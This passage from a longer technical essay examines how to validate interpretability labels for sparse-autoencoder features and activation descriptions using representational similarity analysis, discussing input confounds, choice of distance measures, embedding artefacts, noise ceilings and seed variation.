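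People both wrote these captions and judged the similarities. A person who notices that a dog looks old may mention it in a caption and consider it in a rating, so some of the agreement comes from a shared sense of what matters. Captions from automatic captioning models did poorly in the same study, which counts somewhat against the sceptic because it means that not just any description of the inputs will reproduce a system's similarities. But the explainers that label features are language models trained on human writing, as are many of the networks they describe, so both may well give weight to the same details.

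### Descriptions that don't need the activations

Descriptions of single activations are especially prone to this problem, because an activation encodes much of the text that produced it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions contain anything that one couldn't get from the text.

Li and colleagues examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into a language model that is processing another prompt, and the model then continues writing. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations at one layer. The questions in a standard benchmark for both methods are about facts related to something in the text, such as the currency of a country it mentions. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same model received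 the text and the question but no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Each number is the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question. Neither method did better than the model given only the text, so a high score on this benchmark isn't evidence that a method reveals anything about the network.

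The methods might in effect recover the text from the activations and then answer from general knowledge. To test whether this could work, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model scored higher than LIT on four of the six kinds of question.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained a Llama model on biographies of them. The model that produced the descriptions had not been trained on the biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes that the names suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% after they shuffled the attributes among the people. With made-up names and attributes, neither method got any answers right, although they had confirmed that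 the Llama model had learned these facts.

After the shuffling, the answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the facts the Llama model had learned. The descriptions were mostly guesses based on the names.

Such guesses could do well in a second-order comparison. Two Japanese-sounding names would probably produce similar activations, and both descriptions would probably mention Japan. The two RDMs would agree on that pair even if the network had learned that one person came from Peru and the other from Norway.

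These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and methods older than the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. But the same doubt applies to the autoencoders' description of the planned rhyme with "rabbit", since anyone who reads a line of verse ending in "grab it" might guess that rhyme. The result of editing the description is stronger evidence, because a guess from the text can't explain it.

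### Labels made for another model

If similar training texts lead different models to develop similar features, labels made for one model might match the geometry of another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this similarity in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through two models and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then compared the decoder directions of the paired features.

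Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B, the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 when the features were paired at random. The score on SVCCA, which measures how strongly combinations of dimensions in the two spaces correlate, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The gap between the RSA and SVCCA scores suggests that the two spaces share many dimensions but arrange individual pairs of features rather differently.

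These scores cover only the features that were easiest to match. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation or blank space, pairs with no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

Suppose labels written for the smaller model match its geometry with a score of 0.42, and someone copies them to the paired features in the larger model. If the labels are related to the larger model's geometry only through the smaller one's, the expected score is about 0.42 × 0.195, or 0.08. The score could be considerably higher if both geometries follow the meanings of the texts. The copied labels might also be correct, because the paired features fire on many of the same tokens.

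If labels copied from another model also matched a model's geometry, that would undermine the claim that a match reveals something particular to one model, but it would not prove the labels wrong. To support the claim, a researcher could check whether the model's own labels match its geometry better than the copied ones do.

### Does a shared geometry imply a shared function?

A defender of the method can reply that two systems with nearly identical geometries must have much in common, wherever the similarity comes from. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) supports this reply with proofs and experiments.

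The measure of representational similarity is how much of the variance in each representation a simple mapping can reconstruct from the other, using the lower score of the two directions. The measure of functional similarity is how much of the original accuracy remains when a small trained connector feeds one network's representation into the later part of another network. This must also work in both directions.

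In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models, the chance that two layers were functionally similar (defined as keeping more than 95% of the original accuracy) approached 100% as their representational similarity approached 1. But many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar. RSA scores closely tracked this measure of representational similarity (R² = 0.912), but Almudévar and Ortega checked this only in simple fully connected networks.

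The networks that relied on a single pixel are consistent with this. On photographs that contained the pixel, those networks and the normal one could all identify the categories, so they had the same ability on those inputs. They differed on photographs without the pixel. A near-perfect match therefore supports a claim about function only for inputs like the ones in the comparison.

The result is also of limited help with labels because it concerns similarities close to 1, whereas Zhang and Wang's correlation between labels and decoder directions was 0.42. "Functional similarity" here means that two representations *could* support the same answers, given a suitable connector. The two networks may still use the information differently, and a label about a feature's effect on the output has to describe that use correctly.

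Research on networks that compute the same function complicates the picture further. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so that the output for an input $x$ is $W_2 W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $Q W_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same because $Q^{-1}$ cancels $Q$. But if the columns of $X$ are the inputs, the table of similarities in the hidden layer changes:

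$$X^\top W_1^\top W_1 X \quad \longrightarrow \quad X^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\, W_1 X$$

The two tables are equal if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, since $Q^\top Q$ is then the identity. Otherwise they generally differ. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange one network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without affecting its output. They did much the same with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, without changing its predictions on the training images.

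Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that even a much more restricted change can alter the table. For example, four neurons might respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If they prefer north, east, south and west, an input pointing north activates only one neuron, an input pointing east activates only another, and the similarity of the two responses is 0. If all four preferences rotate by 45 degrees, the neurons still encode direction perfectly, but each input now activates two neurons equally, the north and east inputs share one active neuron, and the similarity rises to 0.5.

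With more neurons of the same kind, the effect shrinks quickly. By their formula, the similarity could vary by only about 0.025 with 16 neurons. But training sometimes left only four neurons effectively in use, and the effect also appeared in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The more two networks differed in how their neurons' preferences were rotated, the lower their CKA score (r = −0.91), but this rotation had no clear effect on how well a network reproduced the images.

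These results weaken the most extreme sceptical claim, that the inputs alone determine the geometry. If they did, networks that compute the same function on the same inputs would all have the same table. The results are another reason to be careful with mismatches, since labels that fit what a network does might match one version of it and not another.

However, Braun and colleagues also found a case where this freedom disappears. Among their linear networks that compute a given function, those with the smallest weights all have the same table, which the training data fully determine. Their results are compatible with the view that ordinary training favours such solutions. To the extent that it does, the inputs and the task largely fix the geometry of real networks, and anyone who described the training data well could expect a match.

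### Labelling the texts without the activations

A researcher can measure how much of a match comes from the texts by having the same explainer label them without activation data. The researcher then checks how much the real labels improve on that match.

For each feature, the explainer gets the usual excerpts without marks on the tokens where the feature fires. The excerpts also shouldn't be centred on those tokens, because that could reveal which tokens they are. The explainer describes what the excerpts have in common, under the same word limit as before. The researcher then embeds these input-only labels and builds an RDM from them.

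Let $r_{LF}$ be the match score of the real labels, $r_{TF}$ the match score of the input-only labels, and $r_{LT}$ the correlation between the two label RDMs. The partial correlation between the real labels and the features, with the input-only labels held constant, is

$$r_{LF \cdot T} = \frac{r_{LF} - r_{LT}\, r_{TF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{LT}^2)(1 - r_{TF}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the match expected if the real labels were related to the features only through what they share with the input-only labels. The denominator rescales the remainder to between −1 and 1. A Spearman version uses ranks for all three correlations.

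Suppose the real labels score 0.42 and their RDM correlates at 0.80 with that of the input-only labels. The result then depends heavily on how well the input-only labels do:

| Match score of input-only labels | Partial correlation of real labels |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 |

The same score of 0.42 could therefore mean that the activation data contributed a lot to the labels or almost nothing. None of the correlations between labels and features discussed so far included this control.

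Cui and colleagues applied a closely related correction to whole networks. They used regression to predict each network's similarity table from the similarities between the raw inputs, subtracted the prediction, and compared the remainders. The score for the two scrambled networks fell from 0.99 to 0.43, while the score for the two related networks fell only from 0.95 to 0.72. After the correction, the related networks scored as more similar than the scrambled ones.

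They also tested whether RSA could tell 50 pairs of related networks from pairs of networks scrambled with heavy noise. In the first block of layers, RSA identified 18% of the related pairs before correcting for the influence of the inputs and all of them afterwards. In the second block, it identified none before the correction and all afterwards. From the third block on, RSA failed with or without the correction, so a detectable similarity doesn't always remain once the influence of the inputs is removed.

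For labels, a partial correlation near zero wouldn't mean that the labels are wrong. If a feature responds to legal contracts in general, "legal contracts" is the right label whether or not the explainer saw activation data. The choice of texts also depended partly on the network, so the input-only labels already contain some information about it. The control measures only what the explainer learned from seeing where the feature fires. It is cleaner for descriptions of single activations, because the researcher chooses those texts without using the network.

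A positive partial correlation can also mislead, because the input-only labels capture the similarity of the texts imperfectly. Suppose the real and input-only labels both reflect only the similarity of the texts, each set correlates with it at 0.90, and each has a match score of 0.42. Their RDMs would then correlate at 0.81, and the formula would give 0.15 for the real labels, even though they add nothing. One remedy is to have the explainer write a second set of input-only labels and calculate its partial correlation with the same formula. The real labels add something only if their partial correlation is clearly higher than that of the second set.

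The control also removes only the similarities that the input-only labels describe. Texts may resemble one another in ways the explainer doesn't mention, such as sentence length or formatting. Dujmović and colleagues consider such unknown confounds the hardest to deal with and recommend experiments that manipulate the inputs directly. To test a label, one could write new texts in which the supposed trigger appears outside its usual topic, such as cooking times in a chemistry manual, and see whether the feature still fires.

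Another control keeps the texts and the explainer but gives the network random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomised Pythia language models of many sizes. In many settings, the labels for these SAEs did about as well on automatic tests as the labels for SAEs from the trained models. They recommend such random baselines as a routine check, but they didn't compute match scores, so we don't know whether those would also be similar for random and trained networks. If they were, a match could occur without the network having learned anything.

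## How the choice of distance measure changes the result

All of these controls rely on a match score. To compute one, a researcher must choose a distance between features, a distance between labels and a statistic for comparing the two resulting tables of distances. A different choice can turn a good score into a poor one, even if the labels and the network stay the same.

### What a feature adds and what activates it

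Decoder cosine compares what features add, while most labels describe what activates them. A feature active on "Eiffel" and another active on "Leaning" might both make "Tower" a more likely next word. Their decoder directions could then be close, even though accurate labels for them would have little in common.

| Distance between features | What it compares | Labels it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | What the features add to the network's activations | Descriptions of effects |
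| Encoder cosine | The activation patterns that switch the features on | Descriptions of triggers |
| Correlation of activations | Whether the features are strong on the same tokens in a body of text | Descriptions of triggers |
| Overlap of firing | How many tokens activate both features, however strongly | Descriptions of triggers |

Zhang and Wang found that the encoder and decoder directions of the same feature were typically 24 to 50 degrees apart. At 50 degrees, two features with identical decoder directions could have encoder directions 100 degrees apart. The features for "the" and "whose" come fairly close to this, with similar decoder directions but an encoder cosine of only 0.21.

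Zhang and Wang attribute the gap to the need for sparsity. A network's activations cluster around a common direction, so a feature whose encoder pointed in that direction would be active on nearly every token. Training therefore makes encoder directions nearly orthogonal to it. They conclude that encoder directions reflect the need for sparsity more than meaning, and that decoder cosine is the better test of whether two features are redundant.

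Decoder cosine is a reasonable measure of redundancy, because two features that add the same vector have the same effect even if different texts activate them. But this doesn't justify using it to check labels that describe those texts.

The choice of distance measure matters less for features that are near-copies of each other. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched features from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs with those of a newly trained SAE, and most features with a close match by decoder also had a close match by encoder. Decoder and encoder similarity agree less often within a single dictionary. Among pairs with closely aligned decoders, Zhang and Wang found an average encoder cosine of 0.43 for the features that account for most of the activation and 0.66 for the rest.

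The better distance may also depend on the layer. Liu and Deng interpreted the features of Llama-3.1-8B from the weights alone. They listed the ten tokens that best fit each feature's direction and checked whether those tokens were closely related, as "http" and "https" are. Lists based on the encoder and the input tokens often passed in early layers, but less often in later ones. Lists based on the decoder and the output tokens almost never passed in early layers, but passed more often in later ones. This suggests that early features are easier to describe by what activates them, and late features by their effect on the output.

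### Measuring when features are active

Encoder cosine is only a rough guide to whether two features are active together. Before the SAE sets weak activations to zero, the activation of feature *i* on an input *x* is $w_i \cdot x$ plus a constant, where $w_i$ is the encoder direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the network's activations over a body of text, the correlation between two features at this stage is

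$$\frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i)(w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j)}}$$

The correlations between features can all equal the cosines between their encoders only if the network's activations vary equally in all directions. In real networks, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two features with encoders at right angles may still be active together.

A researcher can avoid this problem by correlating the activations themselves, as Balcells and colleagues did between layers, but the result then depends on which text is used. Features for "Eiffel" and "Louvre" might be correlated in travel guides but not in financial news.

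Firing overlap measures how often two features activate on the same tokens, ignoring how strongly they activate. A common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of tokens that activate both features by the number that activate at least one. For the "the" and "whose" features, the index is 0.019, so they are almost unrelated by this measure.

Overlap also depends on how often each feature fires. Even if the rarer of these two features had fired only on tokens that activated the more common one, the overlap would have been 57 tokens out of 316, or 0.18. Such nesting is fairly common. In 15.3% of the decoder-aligned pairs that Zhang and Wang examined, one feature fired largely on tokens that also activated the other. Most pairs in a sparse dictionary hardly ever fire together, so nearly all the entries in an overlap table are close to the maximum distance, and their order is mostly due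 to chance.

In the inputs version of the comparison, two inputs count as similar if they activate many of the same features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared this measure with human judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For each category, they ranked the members by how much their active features overlapped with those for the category's name. In the small Gemma model they used for their main results, the correlation with the human ranking was around zero for most categories. The overlap rankings agreed better with rankings based on the cosine similarity between the network's activations than with the human rankings.

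So switching internal distance measures did not bring the network's geometry closer to human judgment. Descriptions that followed human ideas of typicality might not match that geometry under either measure, even if they were true.

Bolik and colleagues also added adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which features remained active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun alone switched off, and the share grew with each added adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a good description would change much less than the set of active features does.

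### What a low cosine leaves open

A high decoder cosine is more informative than a low one. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* gives evidence for this from Pythia-160M. The researchers looked for cases where a feature already present in the network and a feature added by the next layer together activate a third, the target. They tested each case by removing the added feature's contribution and checking whether the target changed by at least two standard deviations.

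Of 262,735 such triples, 14.5% passed the test. The pass rate was 70.2% when the added feature and the target had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, so a high cosine was a good sign of a real connection. But in 88.0% of the triples that passed, neither of the first two features had a cosine that high with the target. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would still have missed 62.1% of the passing triples. In a partial test on Gemma-3-4B, the share of passing triples with both cosines below 0.7 was smaller, at 53.6%.

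The percentages suggest that features with distant decoders may be closely connected in other ways, which matters for a match score because distant pairs make up most of a random sample. The percentages don't apply directly to labels, because these features come from different SAEs and one feature can activate another without having a similar meaning.

### Shared wording in labels

A text embedding reflects a label's wording as well as its meaning. Explainers often begin labels with stock phrases such as "references to", and two labels that share an opening can have similar embeddings even if their subjects are unrelated.

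The four features from the worked example show how a label's opening words can affect its similarity to other labels. Suppose the explainer writes "references to dog breeds" and "references to Python errors" but keeps "cats" and "JavaScript syntax". In a simple model, the opening "references to" adds a component to the label's vector that is as long as the subject's and at right angles to every subject. If two subjects have a similarity of *s*, their labels have a similarity of (1 + *s*)/2 when both have the opening and *s*/√2 when only one does.

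| Pair | Feature rank | Label dissimilarity, no openings | Label dissimilarity, two openings | New label rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB (dog–cat) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2 |
| CD (Python–JavaScript) | 2 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 3 |
| BD (cat–JavaScript) | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 6 |
| AD (dog–JavaScript) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 5 |
| AC (dog–Python) | 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 |
| BC (cat–Python) | 6 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 4 |

Dog breeds and Python errors are now the closest pair. Spearman's correlation falls from 0.486 to 0.086 and Pearson's from 0.94 to 0.53, although the labels' meanings have not changed. The correlations fall because only some of the labels have the stock opening. If all four had it, every dissimilarity would be exactly half its original value and neither correlation would change.

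*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) tries several remedies for the same problem in questionnaire items. One is to delete words that occur in at least half of the items. Another is to estimate how much similarity comes from shared words and length, then subtract it. The most thorough is to rewrite each item 30 times without the stock phrases and average the embeddings. Any of these would work for labels, though deleting common words would miss a phrase that only a third of the labels share.

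McCann counted 235 different labels among 722 hand-annotated features, and 101 of the features were labeled "plural nouns". Those 101 features form 5,050 pairs with identical labels, which no embedding model can separate. The features come from two models and many layers, so no single comparison would include them all, but labels written by language models are likely to repeat at least as often.

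### Length and negation

The length of a text can also affect its embedding. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and, separately, to their first 150. With the embedding model BGE, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.452 for the short versions to 0.612 for the long ones. With another model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length they tried.

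The difference in level between the two models doesn't affect the correlation, because adding a constant to every entry leaves it unchanged. The change with length varies between entries, so it can affect the correlation. This may matter little for feature labels, which are usually short, but descriptions of single activations can run to several paragraphs. If features for code tended to get longer labels than features for single words, part of the match could come from length.

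*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that changes of subject within a text, rather than its length, may cause the problem. Many embedding models average over a text's tokens, so a text that covers several subjects gets a vector somewhere between them. On this account, labels that list several unrelated triggers are most at risk, because they would be moderately similar to everything.

Liu and Shu tested the influence of length by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length. This reproduced 81% of a difference between two political groups that had looked like a real change in what people wrote. A researcher could likewise replace each label with another of similar length and check how much of the match remains.

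Embedding models also handle negation badly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to the negation, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. This example was harder than average for the models. The paraphrase was closer than the negation for 77% of the sentence pairs that people had judged nearly equivalent, but the negation was closer for about half of the pairs judged only roughly equivalent.

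Long texts can make the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

Accurate labels sometimes need a negation to exclude an exception. For example, the best label for the "sta-" feature that Kim and colleagues' tool displayed might be "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'", and the best label for its neighbour would be "the word 'state'". The two features should almost never fire on the same token, but an embedding model would probably put their labels close together, perhaps closer than if the first label had left out the exception.

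### Comparing the two tables

The statistics for comparing RDMs rest on different assumptions about the numbers in them. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that cosine similarity allows two RDMs to have different scales but treats zero as meaningful in both. Pearson correlation also allows a constant difference between them, and Spearman correlation doesn't require their relationship to be linear.

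All three treat the entries as if they were independent, but entries that share an item are not. If noise disturbs the vector for feature A, all of A's distances change together. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, calculate that under simple assumptions the errors in two distances that share an item have a correlation of 0.25. Their whitened cosine allows for this:

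$$r_w = \frac{d^\top V^{-1} m}{\sqrt{(d^\top V^{-1} d)(m^\top V^{-1} m)}}$$

Here $d$ and $m$ list the entries above the diagonal in the two tables, and $V$ contains the covariances among the errors. Without $V$, this is the ordinary cosine. In simulated brain experiments, whitening helped researchers pick the correct model more often, and the advantage grew with the number of items.

For 2,000 features, $V$ would have almost two million rows, but there is no need to build it. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that with ordinary squared distances and independent, equal noise, the whitened cosine is the same as linear CKA, which requires only two 2,000-by-2,000 tables. The noise model fits labels imperfectly because decoder directions have no measurement noise after training. But one bad label affects every pair that includes it, and whitening is meant to handle this kind of dependence.

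The next table shows all four statistics for the worked example. In "Topics exchanged", the animal features have the programming labels and the programming features have the animal labels. In "Topics split", features A to D have the labels "dog breeds", "Python errors", "cats" and "JavaScript syntax". In the last column, all the labels are equally far apart, so they contain no information about which features are similar.

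| Statistic | Correct labels | Topics exchanged | Topics split | Labels equally far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.66 | undefined |
| Pearson | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.57 | undefined |
| Cosine | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Labels whose correlation with the features is clearly negative still have an ordinary cosine of 0.80 here. Dissimilarities are almost all positive, so the cosine between two tables is high almost regardless of their pattern. The whitened cosine has a milder form of the same problem, so Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing it with the score for equally distant items, which is 0.81 here. Whitening doesn't help distinguish the correct labels from those with the topics exchanged.

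For labels, a rank correlation is the safest default, because there is no good reason to expect a linear relationship between decoder cosine and text similarity. If many labels are identical, Diedrichsen and colleagues' advice on tied predictions would favour Kendall's $\tau_A$ over Spearman's correlation. Kendall's $\tau_A$ compares the order of every pair of entries and gives no credit for ties.

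### Subtracting the average pattern

Researchers often subtract the average vector from every item before measuring similarity, to remove whatever the items have in common. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) show how this can change a conclusion. They simulated a brain region's responses to faces and houses, and subtracting the mean changed the correlation between the two patterns from 0.3 to −1. With only two items this always happens, because each centred pattern is the other with its sign reversed.

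Garrido and colleagues made the response to faces much more consistent between two halves of the data (a correlation of 0.7) than the response to houses (0.3). After the subtraction, the two responses were equally consistent, so a researcher could have concluded that the region responds as reliably to houses as to faces. They warn that with more items, the subtraction can change the rank order of the similarities, and therefore the result of an RSA.

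The negative correlation that centring forces between features shrinks as the set grows. For *n* centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine is −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1 for two features but only −0.0005 for 2,000. Even in a large set, the centred cosine between two features depends on which other features are included. If someone adds 500 features for code, the average moves towards code, and the centred cosine between "dog breeds" and "cats" changes even though neither feature has changed. Euclidean distance avoids this, because subtracting the same vector from two points leaves the distance between them unchanged.

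Subtracting the mean is sometimes right, because the component that conditions share can be an artefact. Lee and Kable (2018), in *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification*, found that common ways of estimating brain responses create false correlations between conditions measured in the same scanner run. Subtracting each run's mean removed these correlations and made the conditions easier to tell apart.

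The result is less predictable with text embeddings. Liu and Shu centred the embeddings from DeBERTa, an older language model, and rescaled them to equal length. The average similarity was then 0.34 for 10-word texts, 0.03 for 40-word texts and 0.32 for 150-word texts, so text length still affected similarity, though differently from before. They also found that this correction can reverse a real effect.

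### Networks that compute the same thing but look different

Some distortions remain when the distance measure changes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned both perfectly and reported each through its own output, so the two properties had equal roles.

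*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The network still depended on the hard property's weaker signal. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction for the hard property, the network's answers about that property flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same unless the shift was extremely large.

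Lampinen and colleagues then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of properties. Two networks that both computed hard properties looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. They used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to variance, but cosine distance gave similar results. In the follow-up, a network that computed both an easy and a hard property looked almost the same as one that computed only the easy property.

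One reason is that networks tend to learn easy properties first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property before the easy one, the gap narrowed. Another is that different ways of computing a hard property produce different similarities in the hidden layers. Some image networks showed the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn.

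A true statement in a description of a single activation can therefore add almost nothing to the match. Suppose the two properties are independent, lie in perpendicular directions and are the only things that vary, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. If we compare squared distances, descriptions that mention only the easy property would have a Pearson correlation of 0.995 with the network, while those that mention only the hard property would have a correlation of 0.10, even though they are just as true and the network relies on both properties equally.

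Comparing SAE features by decoder cosine removes part of this bias, because cosine ignores how strongly each feature is active. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAE training favours directions with high variance, since they contribute most to the reconstruction error. The SAE may therefore never learn a feature for a weakly represented property, and comparing the features it did learn will not detect that property, whichever distance measure is used.

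### Choosing the distance before seeing the score

Four distances between features, three embedding models and four ways of comparing tables give 48 possible match scores for the same labels. A researcher who computes them all and reports the best will usually make the labels look better than they are. It is safer to choose one combination in advance, based on what the labels are supposed to get right.

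If a label should predict when its feature is active, the natural measure is the correlation of activations on texts that the explainer has not seen. If it should describe the feature's effect, decoder cosine is more suitable. Comparing how two features change the output when they are turned up would be more direct. For "the" and "whose", Zhang and Wang found a cosine of 0.94 between the two effects, well above the cosine between the decoders. If the label only needs to name the topic, a coarse match on either kind of distance may be enough.

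The other scores are still worth reporting because differences between them can be informative. Suppose labels written from activating texts score 0.40 against the correlation of activations but only 0.15 against decoder cosine. The most likely explanation is that the labels describe what activates the features fairly well but describe the features' effects badly. If the ranking of two explainers depends on the embedding model, the comparison hasn't shown that either one writes better labels.

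## How high a score could be, and how high chance would make it

A match score of 0.42 is hard to judge without knowing the highest possible score and the scores chance would produce. It would be an excellent result if no labels could have scored above 0.45, but almost no evidence that the labels are correct if randomly assigned labels often scored 0.40. Neuroscientists who use RSA estimate both values, and researchers can adapt their methods to labels.

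### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of a brain area won't correlate perfectly with recordings from it, because the recordings are noisy and people's brains differ. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines the *noise ceiling* as the correlation the true model would be expected to reach with such data.

Nobody has the true model, so researchers estimate an upper and a lower bound on its score. For the upper bound, they average all the subjects' RDMs, correlate each subject's RDM with that average, and take the mean of the correlations. No other RDM could correlate better with these subjects on average. The true model would do slightly worse, because the average includes each subject's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's RDM with the average of the *other* subjects' RDMs. This average excludes the subject's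 own noise but comes from limited data, so the true model should do better.

Suppose there are *K* subjects with independent noise, and any two of their RDMs have a correlation of *r*. The bounds are then

$$\text{upper} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}} \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-2)r}{K-1}}}$$

and the true model's correlation with a single subject is √*r*. If *r* is 0.5, the true model scores 0.71. Five subjects give bounds of 0.63 and 0.77, and twenty give 0.69 and 0.72.

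Nili and colleagues use the ceiling to decide what to improve. Researchers need a better model if the best one scores below the ceiling, and better data if it reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1.

A model can reach the ceiling without being right. Nili and colleagues simulated 12 subjects viewing 92 images, so they knew the true model. When they used Spearman's correlation, the true model reached the ceiling, but two simpler models that only sorted the images into categories also reached it and scored significantly higher. Kendall's $\tau_A$ ranked the true model first. Labels that name only a topic resemble those simpler models, since they make many pairs of features equally dissimilar. Such labels might also reach the ceiling and outscore more precise ones.

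### Repeated runs in place of subjects

For labels, repeated runs of an explainer can take the place of subjects. Each run labels every feature and produces its own label RDM. The correlation between the RDMs from two runs is the *reliability* of the labels. If it averages 0.5 across all pairs of five runs, the bounds are again 0.63 and 0.77, so no feature RDM can correlate above 0.77 on average with the five label RDMs.

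The ceiling depends on what changes between runs. Running the same explainer twice on the same excerpts shows only how much its wording varies by chance. Drawing new excerpts also shows how much the labels depend on which excerpts the explainer sees. Using a different language model as the explainer also shows how much labels vary between explainers. Each change would normally lower the reliability, so a researcher who reports a ceiling should also report what varied.

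It also matters whether the score is for one set of labels or an average over several. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* estimates a ceiling for RDMs averaged over a group of infants. The method splits the group into random halves, correlates the halves' average RDMs, and corrects for the fact that each half contains only half of the data. If the halves have a correlation of *h*, the full group's ceiling is

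$$\sqrt{\frac{2h}{1+h}}$$

If a researcher averages the label RDMs from ten runs, each with a reliability of 0.5, the average of any five runs would have a correlation of 0.83 with the average of the other five, so the ceiling for all ten would be 0.95. The ceiling for a single run is 0.71, and this is the relevant one for checking the labels on Neuronpedia, where readers see one label per feature.

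A similar reference point would help in interpreting the label ratings that Song and colleagues collected for features matched across two SAEs. Their main text gives an average rating of 8.28 out of 10 for the closest matches, but not the rating for two labels written independently for the *same* feature. If that second rating were 8.5, the matched features would have labels about as similar as the explainer could make them, whereas a rating of 9.8 would leave a real difference to explain.

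### SAEs from different seeds

The features can vary too, since two SAEs trained on the same network with different random seeds (starting points) learn somewhat different dictionaries. One could treat the two dictionaries as repeated measurements of the network's features and calculate the reliability of the feature RDM in the same way.

Second-order comparison is harder between two SAEs than between brains, where all the subjects see the same stimuli. Feature 17 in one SAE has no particular connection to feature 17 in the other, so the researcher has to match the features first.

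Song and colleagues found that how well features match depends on the type of SAE and on how often a feature is active. They cite earlier work in which standard SAEs shared as few as 30% of their features. In their own experiments on Pythia-160M, the average cosine between matched features was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The average was 0.514 for the 127 rarest features and 0.964 for the 33 most common.

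The lowest group of matched pairs, with cosines of 0.11 or less, is no closer than chance would produce. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and if 16,384 directions were drawn at random in that space, the one closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it, ignoring sign. If a researcher drops such weakly matched pairs, the reliability describes only the features that both SAEs learned, but keeping them counts unrelated features as noisy copies of each other.

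SAEs trained with different seeds can match poorly even when their features are good. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. Each true feature had a close counterpart among the learned ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the average between matched features from different seeds was only 0.77. With spare capacity, each SAE could learn a different but equally good set of features.

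If the labels are meant to describe one particular SAE, variation between seeds can arguably be ignored, because that SAE's decoder directions are known exactly and the reliability of the feature RDM is 1. Variation between seeds counts as noise only if the SAE is supposed to estimate something about the network that another SAE should also find.

### An illustration with invented reliabilities

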